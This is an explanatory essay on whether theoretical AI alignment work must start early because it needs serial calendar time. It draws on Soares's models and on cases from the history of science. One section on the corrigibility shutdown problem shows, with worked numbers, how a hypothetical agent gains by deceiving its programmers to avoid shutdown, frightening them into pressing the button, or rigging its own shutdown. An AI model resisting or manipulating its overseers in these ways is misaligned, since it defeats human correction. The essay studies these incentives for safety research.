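# Serial research time as a reason to start theoretical alignment work early

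## What the argument says and the terms it uses

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Some alignment researchers argue that the theoretical part of this work, which consists of concepts, definitions and proofs, has to start many years before anyone knows whether it will matter. They say each step depends on the one before it, so adding money and staff later cannot make up for a late start. On this view, the scarce resource is serial time, which is the calendar time that a chain of dependent research steps needs, however many people work on it.

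The argument is most interesting to someone who doubts its starting point but does not rule it out. Suppose a foundation has a fixed budget for alignment research. Its staff think that experiments will probably be enough, and that researchers will keep finding unwanted behaviour in AI systems and training it away, but they are not certain. The foundation must decide whether to fund mathematical theory now or hold the money until experiments start to fail.

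Well-informed people hold views close to the foundation's. The alignment researcher Jan Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most language models of the time to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried. He argued that people could still check what those models did by reading the transcripts, so nobody had yet had to oversee a system too clever to check. Leike agreed, telling Transformer for *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode".

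### Theory, experiment and two kinds of year

Theoretical alignment work is work on the concepts, definitions and theorems needed to say what a safely directed AI is and why a method would produce one. Empirical alignment work is experimenting on existing AI systems to find, measure and reduce unwanted behaviour. Some projects fall between the two. For example, the Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lists a theory of training dynamics among its research topics. Researchers would try to identify the few variables that describe a model as it learns, and find out whether those variables could forecast when it is likely to start scheming against its developers. They can test such a theory against real training runs, but have no similarly quick way to test a definition of an ideally correctable agent, so the case for starting early may not be equally strong for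 both.

A person-year is one researcher working for one year. It measures labour, not elapsed time. Sixty person-years might mean sixty people for one year or three people for twenty, and the two are interchangeable only if the tasks are independent. Sixty people can read a pile of transcripts far faster than three, but if the next theorem needs a definition that nobody has found, most of the sixty have to wait for it or guess. The minimum duration of a piece of research, written S, is the shortest calendar time in which unlimited staff could finish it.

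A hard world is one where alignment fails without new theory, and an easy world is one where experiment and iteration suffice. These terms only roughly match the scales that AI companies use. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a range of scenarios, from optimistic ones, where existing training methods are already largely sufficient, to pessimistic ones, where safety is essentially unsolvable. A hard world is less pessimistic than that extreme, because theory would not help with an unsolvable problem. Hubinger uses a scale drawn by Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as difficult as building a steam engine, the Apollo programme, or solving the P versus NP problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks the Apollo level is very possible. But Apollo was mostly a giant engineering effort based on known physics, and much of what Hubinger recommends is experimental. Alignment could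 be extremely difficult even in an easy world, so the argument from serial time needs the narrower claim that new theory is indispensable.

### An example: the agent that accepts correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) tries to define mathematically an agent that lets its makers correct it. Most of the researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. An agent here is a system that chooses whichever action has the highest expected score, and a utility function assigns the scores. Almost any utility function gives a capable agent a reason to resist being switched off, because an agent that is off scores badly. The researchers wanted a "corrigible" agent, one without that incentive. They thought that adding penalties for deception was the wrong approach, because the agent would then search for deceptions the penalties didn't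 cover.

They reduced the problem to a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one function, $U_N$, for the agent's normal goals and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function that meets five requirements:

- the agent shuts down if someone presses the button;
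- it has no incentive to prevent the pressing;
- it has no incentive to cause the pressing;
- it has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they obey the button too;
- otherwise it pursues $U_N$.

The obvious way to combine $U_N$ and $U_S$ is to score the agent by $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and by $U_S$ if somebody does. This fails because the relative values of the two outcomes can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 points, shutdown is worth 2, and the programmers are as likely as not to press. The agent expects 6 points. If deceiving the programmers lowers its normal score by 1 point but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 points, so it does better by deceiving them. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 gives the agent a reason to cause a press instead. It expects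 15 points if it doesn't interfere, but 18.9 if it gives up 1 point of its normal score to frighten the programmers into pressing nine times in ten.

To remove the imbalance, the authors used a variation on a technique by one of their number, Stuart Armstrong. Their version adds a correction to the shutdown score, which depends on the agent's first action $a$:

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$$

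The first term gives the agent the score it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. The agent shuts down when told to, but its expected total is the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up any normal score to change the odds of a press.

The same equation produces two new faults. First, an agent writing software for heavy construction machinery would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey the shutdown button. Their obedience matters only if someone presses the button, and in that case the correction cancels any loss. Armstrong's original version avoids this fault, but it still gives agents a reason to act as if they held false beliefs, and so to take bad gambles. Second, the agent gains by arranging its own shutdown whenever the news is bad. If a coin toss is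 worth 10 points on heads and nothing on tails, an agent that just watches expects 5 points. An agent that builds a small arm to press the button on tails expects 10, because the formula counts only the cases where the button stays unpressed, and in all of those the coin has landed heads.

Soares and colleagues left the problem "wide-open". They thought a better treatment of counterfactuals might fix the coin-toss fault. The machinery fault looked harder to fix, since compensating the agent seemed fairly central to the technique. They also could not say how much an agent should give up to keep its creations obedient, or what "shut down" means for an agent halfway through constructing a building. They wrote that the framework of utility maximisation might have to be abandoned. The sequence is a small example of serial work, because the formula was a response to the failure of the simple mixture,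 and its own faults were hard to see before someone had written it down.

Later work has made progress on the problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a construction that, according to the paper, meets four of the five requirements, with an extension for the remaining one, about successor agents. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that compare only futures of equal length, so that they gain nothing by prolonging their own operation. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), David Thorstad replies that such solutions sacrifice too much performance, and that the arguments for the problem's difficulty rest on unsupported assumptions about what else an agent values. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still lists stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem. It also describes a rival idea from the researcher Paul Christiano, that rewarding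 deference in training may be enough to produce a stably corrigible system. If Christiano is right, experiments could achieve what researchers tried to achieve with mathematics in 2015.

A more basic objection is that developers train modern AI systems on examples rather than writing utility functions into them. MIRI's later account, reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), addresses this with an analogy to addition. Someone who knows only a few sums and has no general concept of addition cannot easily choose training examples for it or test whether a system has learned it. Similarly, trainers with a definition of corrigibility would know what to aim for. This is plausible, but it does not show that trainers would fail without a definition.

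Eleven years without an agreed solution don't show that the problem needs eleven years, because a problem can also stay open when too few people work on it. MIRI ran workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but according to the same account "nobody came up with a really good idea". The account also says that the world has spent far less effort on the question than on string theory.

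### From serial depth to serial time

The worry that research must be done in sequence is slightly older than the corrigibility paper. In June 2013 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* that the total serial depth of the research was the most likely reason for failing to build "friendly" AI, an older term for aligned AI. A year later the philosopher Toby Ord made the point in general terms in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, and he suggested that deep research may have the same structure. He also gave reasons for delay, chiefly "nearsightedness", by which he meant that the further off a danger is, the less we know about which work will matter.

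In the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from about the same time, Soares and Benja Fallenstein wanted theoretical understanding to come before application and accepted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of the principle in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on the problem. In 2022 Soares made a stronger claim than any of these, calling serial labour the bottleneck of the whole field, and included a numerical model.

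### The five premises

We need two more quantities to state the argument exactly. The time left, D, is the number of years from now until a solution must be in use. The warning time, W, is the number of years from learning that theory is needed until a solution must be in use. The argument has five premises.

1. **In some worlds theory is necessary.** There is a real chance, perhaps a small one, that experiment alone will not make advanced AI safe.
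2. **That theory has a long minimum duration.** S runs to many years, because the steps depend on one another.
3. **Later money or labour cannot shorten it enough.** By definition, extra people cannot push the work below S. Money might still buy something that changes S itself, such as AI systems that do the research much faster than people can.
4. **Warning will come too late to start then.** W is shorter than S. Anthropic gives one reason to expect this: signs of a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot".
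5. **Work done now will still be relevant.** The AI systems that finally matter will resemble today's theoretical models closely enough for the results to carry over.

The conclusion is that a funder should pay for some theory now, even at low credence in hard worlds.

Theory begun today arrives in time if S is no greater than D, while theory begun at the warning arrives in time only if S is no greater than W. Starting early therefore determines whether theory arrives in time only when S is longer than W but no longer than D. Suppose the foundation has 15 years left and expects 4 years of warning. Theory that needs 3 years can wait for the warning. Theory that needs 12 years must begin within the next 3, so that researchers have finished 8 years of the work when the warning comes. Theory that needs 30 years will be late even if it begins today, unless someone slows AI development or finds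 a faster way to do the research. When S is longer than D, the depth of alignment theory is a reason to spend money on gaining time, although people who think the theory is very deep sometimes treat that depth as a reason to fund the theory itself.

The limits of adding researchers and the history of science both test premise 2, the long minimum duration. The AI mathematics of 2026 is the most direct challenge to premise 3, because it shows how much machines can shorten theoretical work. Premise 1 depends partly on how much empirical alignment research can achieve when many people and machines do it at once. What late money can buy matters for both premise 3 and premise 4, since a funder who can buy speed needs less warning. The case for waiting is an argument against premise 5. Even if all five premises hold, the phrase "even at low credence" needs its own defence, which depends on how small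 a chance of a hard world can still justify the cost.

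## Why adding researchers may not shorten the work

The clearest argument that extra staff cannot speed up alignment theory is a calculation by Nate Soares (2022) in *A note about differential technological development*. He was responding to AI researchers who admitted that their work made AI more capable but said that it advanced alignment even more. Soares thought they were wrong to weigh one kind of labour against another, because he expected calendar time, not labour, to run out.

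Suppose that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which comes to the same 900 person-years. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. Even if all four are done at the same time, the whole project needs at least 25 years.

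Now suppose that advanced AI is 26 years away, and that someone's research would supply all 900 person-years of the divisible work but also bring advanced AI forward by two years. The project would gain 90% of the labour it needs, but it would have only 24 years left, one year too few to finish any of the four long pieces. When advanced AI arrived, 996 of the 1,000 person-years would be done and the problem would still be unsolved.

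Starting late does the same damage as speeding up AI. If a foundation starts the four long pieces two years late and the deadline doesn't change, it also gets 24 years of work on each. Soares aimed his model at people who speed up AI, but it applies equally to people who delay funding theory.

The result depends on the choice of 26 years. With 40 years left, losing two is harmless, and with 20 left the project would fail anyway. The loss changes the outcome only if the time left is between 25 and 27 years, and nobody knows it that precisely. Someone who thought every date in the next 50 years equally likely would estimate that losing two years lowers the chance of success by 4 percentage points. That is a lot if failure means catastrophe, but a funder can weigh it against other things. The trade might even be worth making if nobody was otherwise going to do the 900 person-years of divisible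 work that the project also needs.

### From watching models to building concepts

Soares placed research on a spectrum from parallel to serial. He put what he called "AI psychologizing" at the parallel end. If researchers had a fairly comprehensible AI and good tools for looking inside it, a large number of them could study how it thinks, each taking a different part. He doubted that the field would get that far in practice. He put the theoretical understanding of minds and optimisation, and the search for the right concepts to describe them, at the serial end. A good deal of alignment work lies in between. His rule of thumb was that work parallelises better the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave.

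Soares placed concepts at the serial end because they may need new people as well as time. In the worst case, a generation of researchers grows up with a half-working framework, learns enough from it to see what is wrong, and is still young enough to replace it. He thought mathematical analysis and quantum physics had developed this way, and that 25 years was fast for even one such round. That figure depends largely on whether science really advances by generations, which is a question for historians. He did not derive it from any list of open problems in alignment.

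A reader of the post pointed out that experimental work has serial stretches too. Before many people could study the inner workings of language models in parallel, somebody had to find out how to interpret that kind of network. So the serial-to-parallel spectrum may describe stages of research better than fields, since a few people often have to struggle with a new method before hundreds can use it.

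### A formula for the limit

The arithmetic generalises easily. If S is the minimum duration, P the divisible labour in person-years and N the number of staff, the total time is

$$T(N) = S + \frac{P}{N}$$

Suppose a project requires 25 years of serial work plus 900 person-years of work that can be divided among researchers. A staff of 180 would need 30 years, and a staff of 1,800 would need 25.5. Increasing the staff to 18,000 would save less than six more months, and no increase could bring the total below 25 years. In computing, Amdahl's law describes the same limit on how much faster a program can run with more processors.

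The formula assumes that the divisible work starts only after the serial work is finished. In Soares's version the two can overlap, so four people can work on the long pieces for 25 years while 36 others complete the remaining 900 person-years. These 40 people would finish as soon as 40,000 would. The formula also overstates how much large teams help. It assumes the divisible work can be split without limit, although Soares's pieces take five years each, and it leaves out the time that people in a large group spend keeping one another informed.

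Speeding up each researcher differs from hiring more of them. If everyone works g times as fast, all of T, including S, shrinks by a factor of g. Katja Grace (2013), in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, used this point against Yudkowsky's worry that a faster-growing economy would leave less time for alignment. She replied that growth without much growth in population lets each person do more in a working life, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, each starting out ignorant. She argued that this is like slowing time down for the researcher.

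Soares thought that good partners and support staff could make a leading researcher about twice as fast. Readers suggested having someone else cook the researcher's meals and mow the lawn, and keeping specialists in higher mathematics on call as tutors. Doubling the researcher's speed would cut Soares's 25 years to 12.5, saving far more time than any number of extra people working on the divisible part could. But the 25 years may already include such help, because he described the figure as optimistic about what people can do in a rush.

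### Researchers who do not stack

In a later post, Soares gave another reason why the field needs a lot of serial time. He said that researchers "stack" if quadrupling a team of highly skilled people lets them finish in about a quarter of the time, and he did not think the leading alignment researchers stacked. In his view, whenever somebody arrived with enough vision and drive to change the field, they pushed in a new direction. He saw no synergy between the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. He thought that adding John Wentworth did not really speed up either of them, that adding Adam Shimi did not speed up any of those three, and that Vanessa Kosoy's work did not overlap with that of the other four.

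He allowed that a leader sometimes finds one or two close collaborators, as Kosoy seemed to have done. He had tried a few ways to get several people capable of leading research to pursue the same direction, and had failed, though he said other people might succeed. He did not blame anyone for this. The space of possible approaches is enormous, most people cannot make progress without an intuition to guide them, and a new person's intuition is likely to suggest a different direction.

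Five names and one person's attempts to organise his colleagues are thin evidence, and Soares's readers offered other explanations. One blamed incentives, arguing that academic journals make researchers build on earlier work by refusing to publish concepts that are merely reinvented, while the online forums where much alignment theory appears reward people for inventing their own formalism. Another thought Soares should have expected to fail at first, because being good at research does not make someone good at managing researchers.

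A reader with experience of academia guessed that two competent researchers have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing a new problem in a similar way and getting on well enough to make each other more productive. At those odds, a field of ten researchers has 45 pairs and will probably contain no match. A field of a hundred has 4,950 pairs and can expect between 5 and 25 matches. The guess is only an impression, but so is the claim the reader was answering. If the guess is roughly right, researchers failed to make each other more productive because there were so few of them, and a funder could make productive matches more common by recruiting widely.

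### What several independent attempts can buy

Soares described a case in which leading researchers make separate attempts at the problem without shortening the work. Suppose every researcher's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of work on it. Then the first solution arrives 30 years after the first researcher started, however many others join in. He called this a crappy toy model, and accepted that real approaches take different amounts of time, so adding people saves at least a little time on average.

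How much time researchers save by pursuing separate directions in parallel depends on how the lengths of those directions vary. One reader proposed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years. A direction that has not yet succeeded then has about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding in the coming year, however long people have been working on it. With n directions under way, the chance of a success in any short period is n times as large, so the first success comes after 30/n years on average. Four researchers working on separate directions without speaking to each other would need 7.5 years on average, the same as if they had divided a single 30-year direction evenly among themselves.

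A constant chance of success is hard to believe for theoretical research. It fits a lottery, where last year's losing tickets don't bring anyone closer to winning. If it also fit theory, a thousand researchers starting from nothing would have a solution in 11 days. When each step depends on the one before, success in the first weeks should be nearly impossible, and the chance should rise as the work matures.

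A more plausible model combines a minimum time with a random part. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, worked it out for computer programs. A Las Vegas algorithm makes random choices as it runs, so any answer it gives is correct but the time it takes varies. A user with many processors can start a copy on each and stop them all when the first one finishes. If no copy can finish before time $x_0$, and the time after that is exponential with mean m, the first of n copies finishes on average after

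$$x_0 + \frac{m}{n}$$

Suppose each direction in alignment theory takes ten years plus an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 20 years. The table compares this model with the two simpler ones. In all three, a single direction takes 30 years on average.

| Directions pursued | Exactly 30 years each | Exponential, mean 30 | Ten-year minimum plus exponential, mean 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
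| 4 | 30 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 20 | 30 years | 1.5 years | 11 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 0.3 years | 10.2 years |

With the ten-year minimum, going from one direction to four saves 15 years, and going from four to twenty saves another 4. Adding directions can never make the work more than three times as fast. Truchet and colleagues tested their method on three standard puzzles, and their predictions matched real runs very well on up to 100 processors and to within about 20 per cent on up to 256. This is good evidence about random search by computer, but nobody has comparable data on how long it takes to invent a theory.

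These models leave out communication, which matters for the dispute about stacking. Suppose a theory takes three steps in order, and each step takes one researcher a random, exponentially distributed time with a mean of ten years. If four researchers work entirely separately, the first complete theory takes about 14.7 years on average. If they publish each step as soon as one of them finds it, and all four then start on the next, the average falls to 7.5 years. One of Soares's readers similarly argued that a newcomer can read what others have tried and so start closer to the solution than they did. Researchers could therefore save one another a lot of time without joining a team, but only if one person's step is useful to the others, and Soares complained that it usually is not.

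Some directions will never succeed, however long people pursue them. If each has a chance q of working, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of n works is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

One reader suggested setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams on the assumption that perhaps 1 per cent of them would succeed. If the teams succeed or fail independently, a hundred would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and a thousand would be almost certain of it. But if there is an even chance that all of them rely on the same false assumption, no number of teams can raise the chance of success above 50 per cent. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, sees this as a severe limitation of present AI systems, because copies of one model have highly correlated biases. He suggests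 that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The habit that worried Soares is an advantage in this respect, because researchers who keep setting off in new directions are less likely to fail for the same reason.

One formula can cover both time and odds if we replace q with F(t), the chance that a single attempt has succeeded by time t. F(t) is zero before the minimum duration, so no number of attempts can succeed by then. Suppose each direction needs ten years plus an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 20 years. For the foundation that has 15 years left and expects 4 years of warning, one direction begun today has a 22 per cent chance of finishing in time, and four have a 63 per cent chance. Even a thousand directions begun at the warning would have no chance, because four years is less than the minimum. If the warning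 came 12 years ahead, twenty directions begun then would have an 86 per cent chance, much better than one begun today. Trying more directions raises the odds and shortens the expected time, but cannot shorten it below the minimum duration. A funder who expects a little more warning than the minimum can make up for a late start by paying for many directions at once, but one who expects less cannot.

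### Can anyone tell in advance which work is serial?

A funder who wants to prioritize serial work has to know which work is serial. One reader objected that Soares's advice assumed an all-knowing, efficient allocator of researchers' hours. Institutions make mistakes, the reader argued, and people may learn where the long chains of serial work are only by doing a lot of parallel research first. When challenged, the reader conceded that the advice does not logically require perfect knowledge, but maintained that the less anyone knows about the problem's structure, the less it should matter that a project looks serial.

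For example, precisely defining corrigibility looks like the first in a long series of problems that must be solved in order, but nobody will need to solve them if Christiano's idea of rewarding deference works. Researchers might also learn from experiments that the series starts with a different problem, in which case they would have spent the early years of theory on the wrong one.

Another participant in the discussion defended Soares by saying that alignment had not yet reached the engineering stage. Nobody knew what solving it would involve even in principle, and researchers first had to find a framework before large numbers of engineers could make small improvements in parallel. This is a reasonable account of why the serial work should come first, but it also makes S very hard to estimate. People who do not know what a solution would look like cannot count the steps towards it, so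 25 years could be far too long or far too short.

Wrongly treating serial work as divisible can do more harm than the reverse mistake. A foundation that delays serial work may be unable to make up the lost years with more money later, whereas one that funds divisible work early has acted sooner than necessary, perhaps with worse information. This is a reason to give some early funding to work that might be serial, provided it is likely to be useful at all.

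### Does building AI have a serial part too?

The time left also depends on how quickly people can build advanced AI, and that work may have a minimum duration too. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that alignment would probably be more mathematical and depend more on insight, whereas people building AI without regard to safety could combine many separate pieces and would gain more from computing power. A richer world with more researchers would then help the builders more. Christiano objected that this view depended on a long list of claims that were unlikely all to be true. In response, Yudkowsky put the odds on the central claim, that alignment contains insight-heavy problems that are harder to divide among researchers working in parallel, at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

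The researcher Wei Dai gave a numerical example in the same discussion. In it, unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and the world currently does 10 units a year on the former and 1 on the latter. With no economic growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5 per cent a year, it arrives in about 35. Wei Dai's concern was that the shorter period leaves less time for something to change the course of events. In both cases, people have done 100 units of work on safe AI when unsafe AI arrives, but with growth they have done it in about a third of the time. This makes no difference if the work is divisible, but a 50-year chain of dependent steps could be finished only in the case without growth.

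One of Soares's readers asked whether he had a similar model for building AI. If the remaining work on building AI is also mostly serial, research on the parts that can be done in parallel does not bring advanced AI much closer, and the trade that Soares condemned is less dangerous. The reader guessed that Soares thought little or no serial work was left in building AI.

Trammell argues that at any moment there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use productively. One reason is that training runs and experiments consist partly of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only technical advances, such as faster chips, shorten each experiment. A million AI researchers would also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating one another's plans. If the limit rises slowly, automating AI research may speed up progress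 without making it explosive. That would leave alignment researchers more calendar time than forecasts based only on the number of AI researchers imply.

The same limit would apply to AI systems working on alignment theory, so a funder could not assume that a million of them would do the work in a millionth of the time. But according to Trammell, better tools for dividing and combining work can raise the limit. He also expects a large one-time jump when machines replace human researchers, because new copies can start with everything that earlier copies know. He proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, to see at what size extra agents mostly repeat others' work.

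## What the history of science shows about theory and elapsed time

Trammell writes that hardly anyone has studied how far research can run in parallel. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise reports no direct evidence on how much time-intensive steps slow research. The closest substitute is the record of how long people took to build theories before AI could help. That record is hard to interpret because several factors affect how many years pass between a question and its answer.

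Some of those years go to dependence, where one step cannot begin until another is finished. Others go to neglect, when almost nobody works on the problem. Researchers may also spend years waiting for a tool or measurement from elsewhere. Only dependence supports the argument for starting theory early, because a funder can fix neglect later by hiring people, and early theorists cannot speed up an experiment they have no part in.

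Fermat's Last Theorem contains all three. Pierre de Fermat stated it around 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. Physics World cites it as a problem that required mathematicians to invent new tools. Wiles started in 1986, after Ken Ribet had shown that the theorem would follow from a conjecture of the 1950s, so the last stage took eight years out of more than 350. Mathematicians had built most of what he started from for other purposes, and a patron in 1700 could not have known to ask for it. But they still had to build it in a certain order. If no other field will supply the tools that alignment theory needs, the time spent making them is dependence and counts towards S.

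### General relativity, 1907 to 1915

Albert Einstein took eight years to get from the first idea of general relativity to the finished equations. In November 1907 he realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. He was the only person who had the idea, but he neglected it for the next three and a half years, publishing nothing more on gravity until June 1911 because he was mostly working on quantum puzzles.

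The next steps did depend on one another. Einstein first worked out a theory of gravitational fields that do not change with time. In the summer of 1912 he saw that he had to describe gravity by the metric tensor, which has ten independent components and fixes the distances between neighbouring points of space and time. The four-dimensional formalism that Hermann Minkowski published in 1908 was crucial to the later work, but according to *Einstein's 1912-1913 struggles with Gravitation Theory* (2012), Einstein applied it only after this insight. He also lacked the mathematics for handling such tensors. Geometers had published it more than a decade earlier, and his old classmate Marcel Grossmann supplied it. Einstein could have learned it in 1908, but he had no reason to until he knew that gravity had to be described by the metric tensor, and even a large team of assistants might not have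 seen a reason to learn it before then.

*Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) describes how Einstein, over the winter of 1912–13, wrote field equations in a notebook that closely resembled the ones he presented on 4 November 1915. He mistakenly gave them up, and in 1913 he and Grossmann instead published the "Entwurf" (outline) theory, whose equations did not keep the same form in every system of coordinates. In *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, Straumann (2011) judges that Einstein narrowly missed the final theory late in 1912 and that conceptual difficulties delayed him by about three years.

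More people would probably have helped Einstein. Nobody had to believe the wrong equations before finding the correct ones, so a colleague who found the error in 1913 could have saved most of the three years. There is some evidence that the right colleague could have done it. After Einstein lectured on his theory in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, the mathematician David Hilbert took up the problem and by November had submitted closely related equations, although historians dispute how complete his first version was. But Grossmann had worked on the abandoned equations with Einstein and did not rescue them.

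The detour was also useful. In 1913 and 1914 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used the Entwurf equations to calculate a small unexplained drift in the orbit of Mercury. They got the wrong number, and Einstein kept the theory anyway. But because they had already done the calculation once, Einstein could get the right value within days of adopting new equations in November 1915, as *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019) recounts.

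General relativity took about four and a half years, not counting the years of neglect, and might have taken less than two if the mistake had also been avoided. The episode can therefore support a value of S above or below the foundation's four years of warning.

### Quantum mechanics, 1925 to 1927

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and light, went from its first paper to a full mathematical form in under two years.

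| Date | Step | What it had to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| July 1925 | Werner Heisenberg reinterprets the equations of mechanics | The partial quantum theory of 1900–1925 |
| September 1925 | Max Born and Pascual Jordan put the idea into the language of matrices | Heisenberg's paper |
| November 1925 | Born, Heisenberg and Jordan extend the theory | Born and Jordan's paper |
| November 1925 | Paul Dirac develops his own version in Cambridge | Heisenberg's paper |
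| Early 1926 | Wolfgang Pauli and Dirac each apply the theory to hydrogen | The new mechanics |
| Early 1926 | Erwin Schrödinger publishes wave mechanics | Louis de Broglie's matter waves of 1924 |
| 1926 | Schrödinger relates the two theories to each other | Both theories |
| March 1927 | Heisenberg formulates the uncertainty principle | The general theory built by Dirac and Jordan |
| May 1927 | John von Neumann gives the theory a rigorous structure | Both theories |

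The work in Göttingen was completely serial, since each paper needed the one before it, but it was also very fast. According to the dates in *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics* (2010), the journal received the second paper 60 days after the first, and the third 50 days after the second. A chain of dependent steps takes a long time only if the steps are both numerous and slow, so the serial-time argument for starting alignment theory early depends on both being true.

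Extra people helped, partly because they knew different things. According to *Quantization is a mystery* (2012), Heisenberg was multiplying matrices without realising it. Born recognised what they were and recruited Jordan, who was 22, and Heisenberg joined in by letter from Copenhagen before the two had finished. This is stacking in Soares's sense, among people who were all capable of leading research. Some effort was also wasted. Dirac and Jordan derived the same basic law independently, and *Uncertainty from Heisenberg to Today* (2019) notes that the physicists and mathematicians in Göttingen seem to have had little contact with each other. Schrödinger, in Zürich, worked in a separate direction without building on Heisenberg at all. His work turned out to lead to the same theory, but nobody could have guaranteed that beforehand.

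But the two years look short only because the count starts in 1925. *The Birth of Quantum Mechanics and the Dirac Equation* (2026) traces the theory back to Max Planck's work in 1900 and through a long series of results by Einstein, Ernest Rutherford, Niels Bohr and others, including the experiments of Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach and of Arthur Compton in the early 1920s. Before 1925, physicists had rules that predicted many results but did not fit together. The historian Max Jammer, quoted in *Chasing Individuation* (2016), called the mixture a "lamentable hodgepodge". Many of the best physicists in Europe worked on the problem during those 25 years, so neglect does not explain the delay. They were partly waiting for experiments and partly finding out, one failure at a time, which classical ideas they had to give up.

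An estimate of S for alignment based on this case therefore depends on whether alignment theory today is more like quantum theory in 1900 or in the spring of 1925. Soares's view that researchers still lack the right concepts suggests it is closer to 1900.

### How long conjectures stay open

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures that the research group AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group recorded when each conjecture was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled. It then estimated the share of conjectures still open at each age, including unsettled ones for as long as each had been open. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely.

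At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being settled in any given year. A foundation with 15 years left would have about an 8.5 per cent chance of seeing a particular conjecture settled in time, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to finish a deep theory by a deadline.

The shape of the curve is less helpful to the argument for early theory. It is a smooth exponential, the lottery pattern again, without the flat early stretch that decades of dependent steps should produce. But this is weak evidence against a long minimum duration, because a list that mixes easy problems needing a few years with hard ones needing a century can produce the same curve.

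A conjecture's age can also be much longer than the time people spent working on it. One that was open for 117 years may have had 100 years in which nobody seriously tried to solve it. Bergal lists several other biases. People may remember old conjectures better if somebody solved them, very recent solutions are fresh in the memory, and difficulty makes a conjecture notable. A question answered within a week rarely gets a Wikipedia entry. The half-life describes famous conjectures and is probably too long for the ordinary lemmas that make up most of a theory.

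### Whether a field needs a new generation

Soares's figure of 25 years rests on the idea that a generation has to grow up with a half-working framework before anyone can replace it. Several founders of quantum mechanics fit this well. Heisenberg, Dirac, Jordan and Pauli were all 25 or younger in 1925, and had been children when Bohr proposed his half-working model of the atom in 1913. *One Hundred Years of Quantum Physics* calls it hardly surprising that the theory needed a new generation. But Born and Schrödinger, who were also founders, were older. Born was 42 and Schrödinger was in his late thirties. Einstein was 36 when he completed general relativity, which replaced a framework he had built himself.

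The best statistical test concerns a related claim by Planck, that new truths win because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studies 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. It uses an algorithm that groups articles by subject to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had been active, and compares these with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

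After a star died, the number of articles by the star's former co-authors fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison group. The number by scientists who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 per cent, and the number of their articles in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent. These outsiders had apparently preferred not to challenge the stars, who do not seem to have blocked them deliberately, since only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the panels that award federal grants.

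Most of the newcomers to the subfield were already scientists working in other areas, and they brought more recent ideas from those areas with them. Azoulay and colleagues add that earlier studies had found little support for the belief that established scientists accept a new paradigm more slowly than novices do. This suggests that Soares may be right that a field needs people who weren't trained in its leaders' frameworks, but wrong that it has to train a new generation to get them. A funder can recruit outsiders from neighbouring fields in a year or two.

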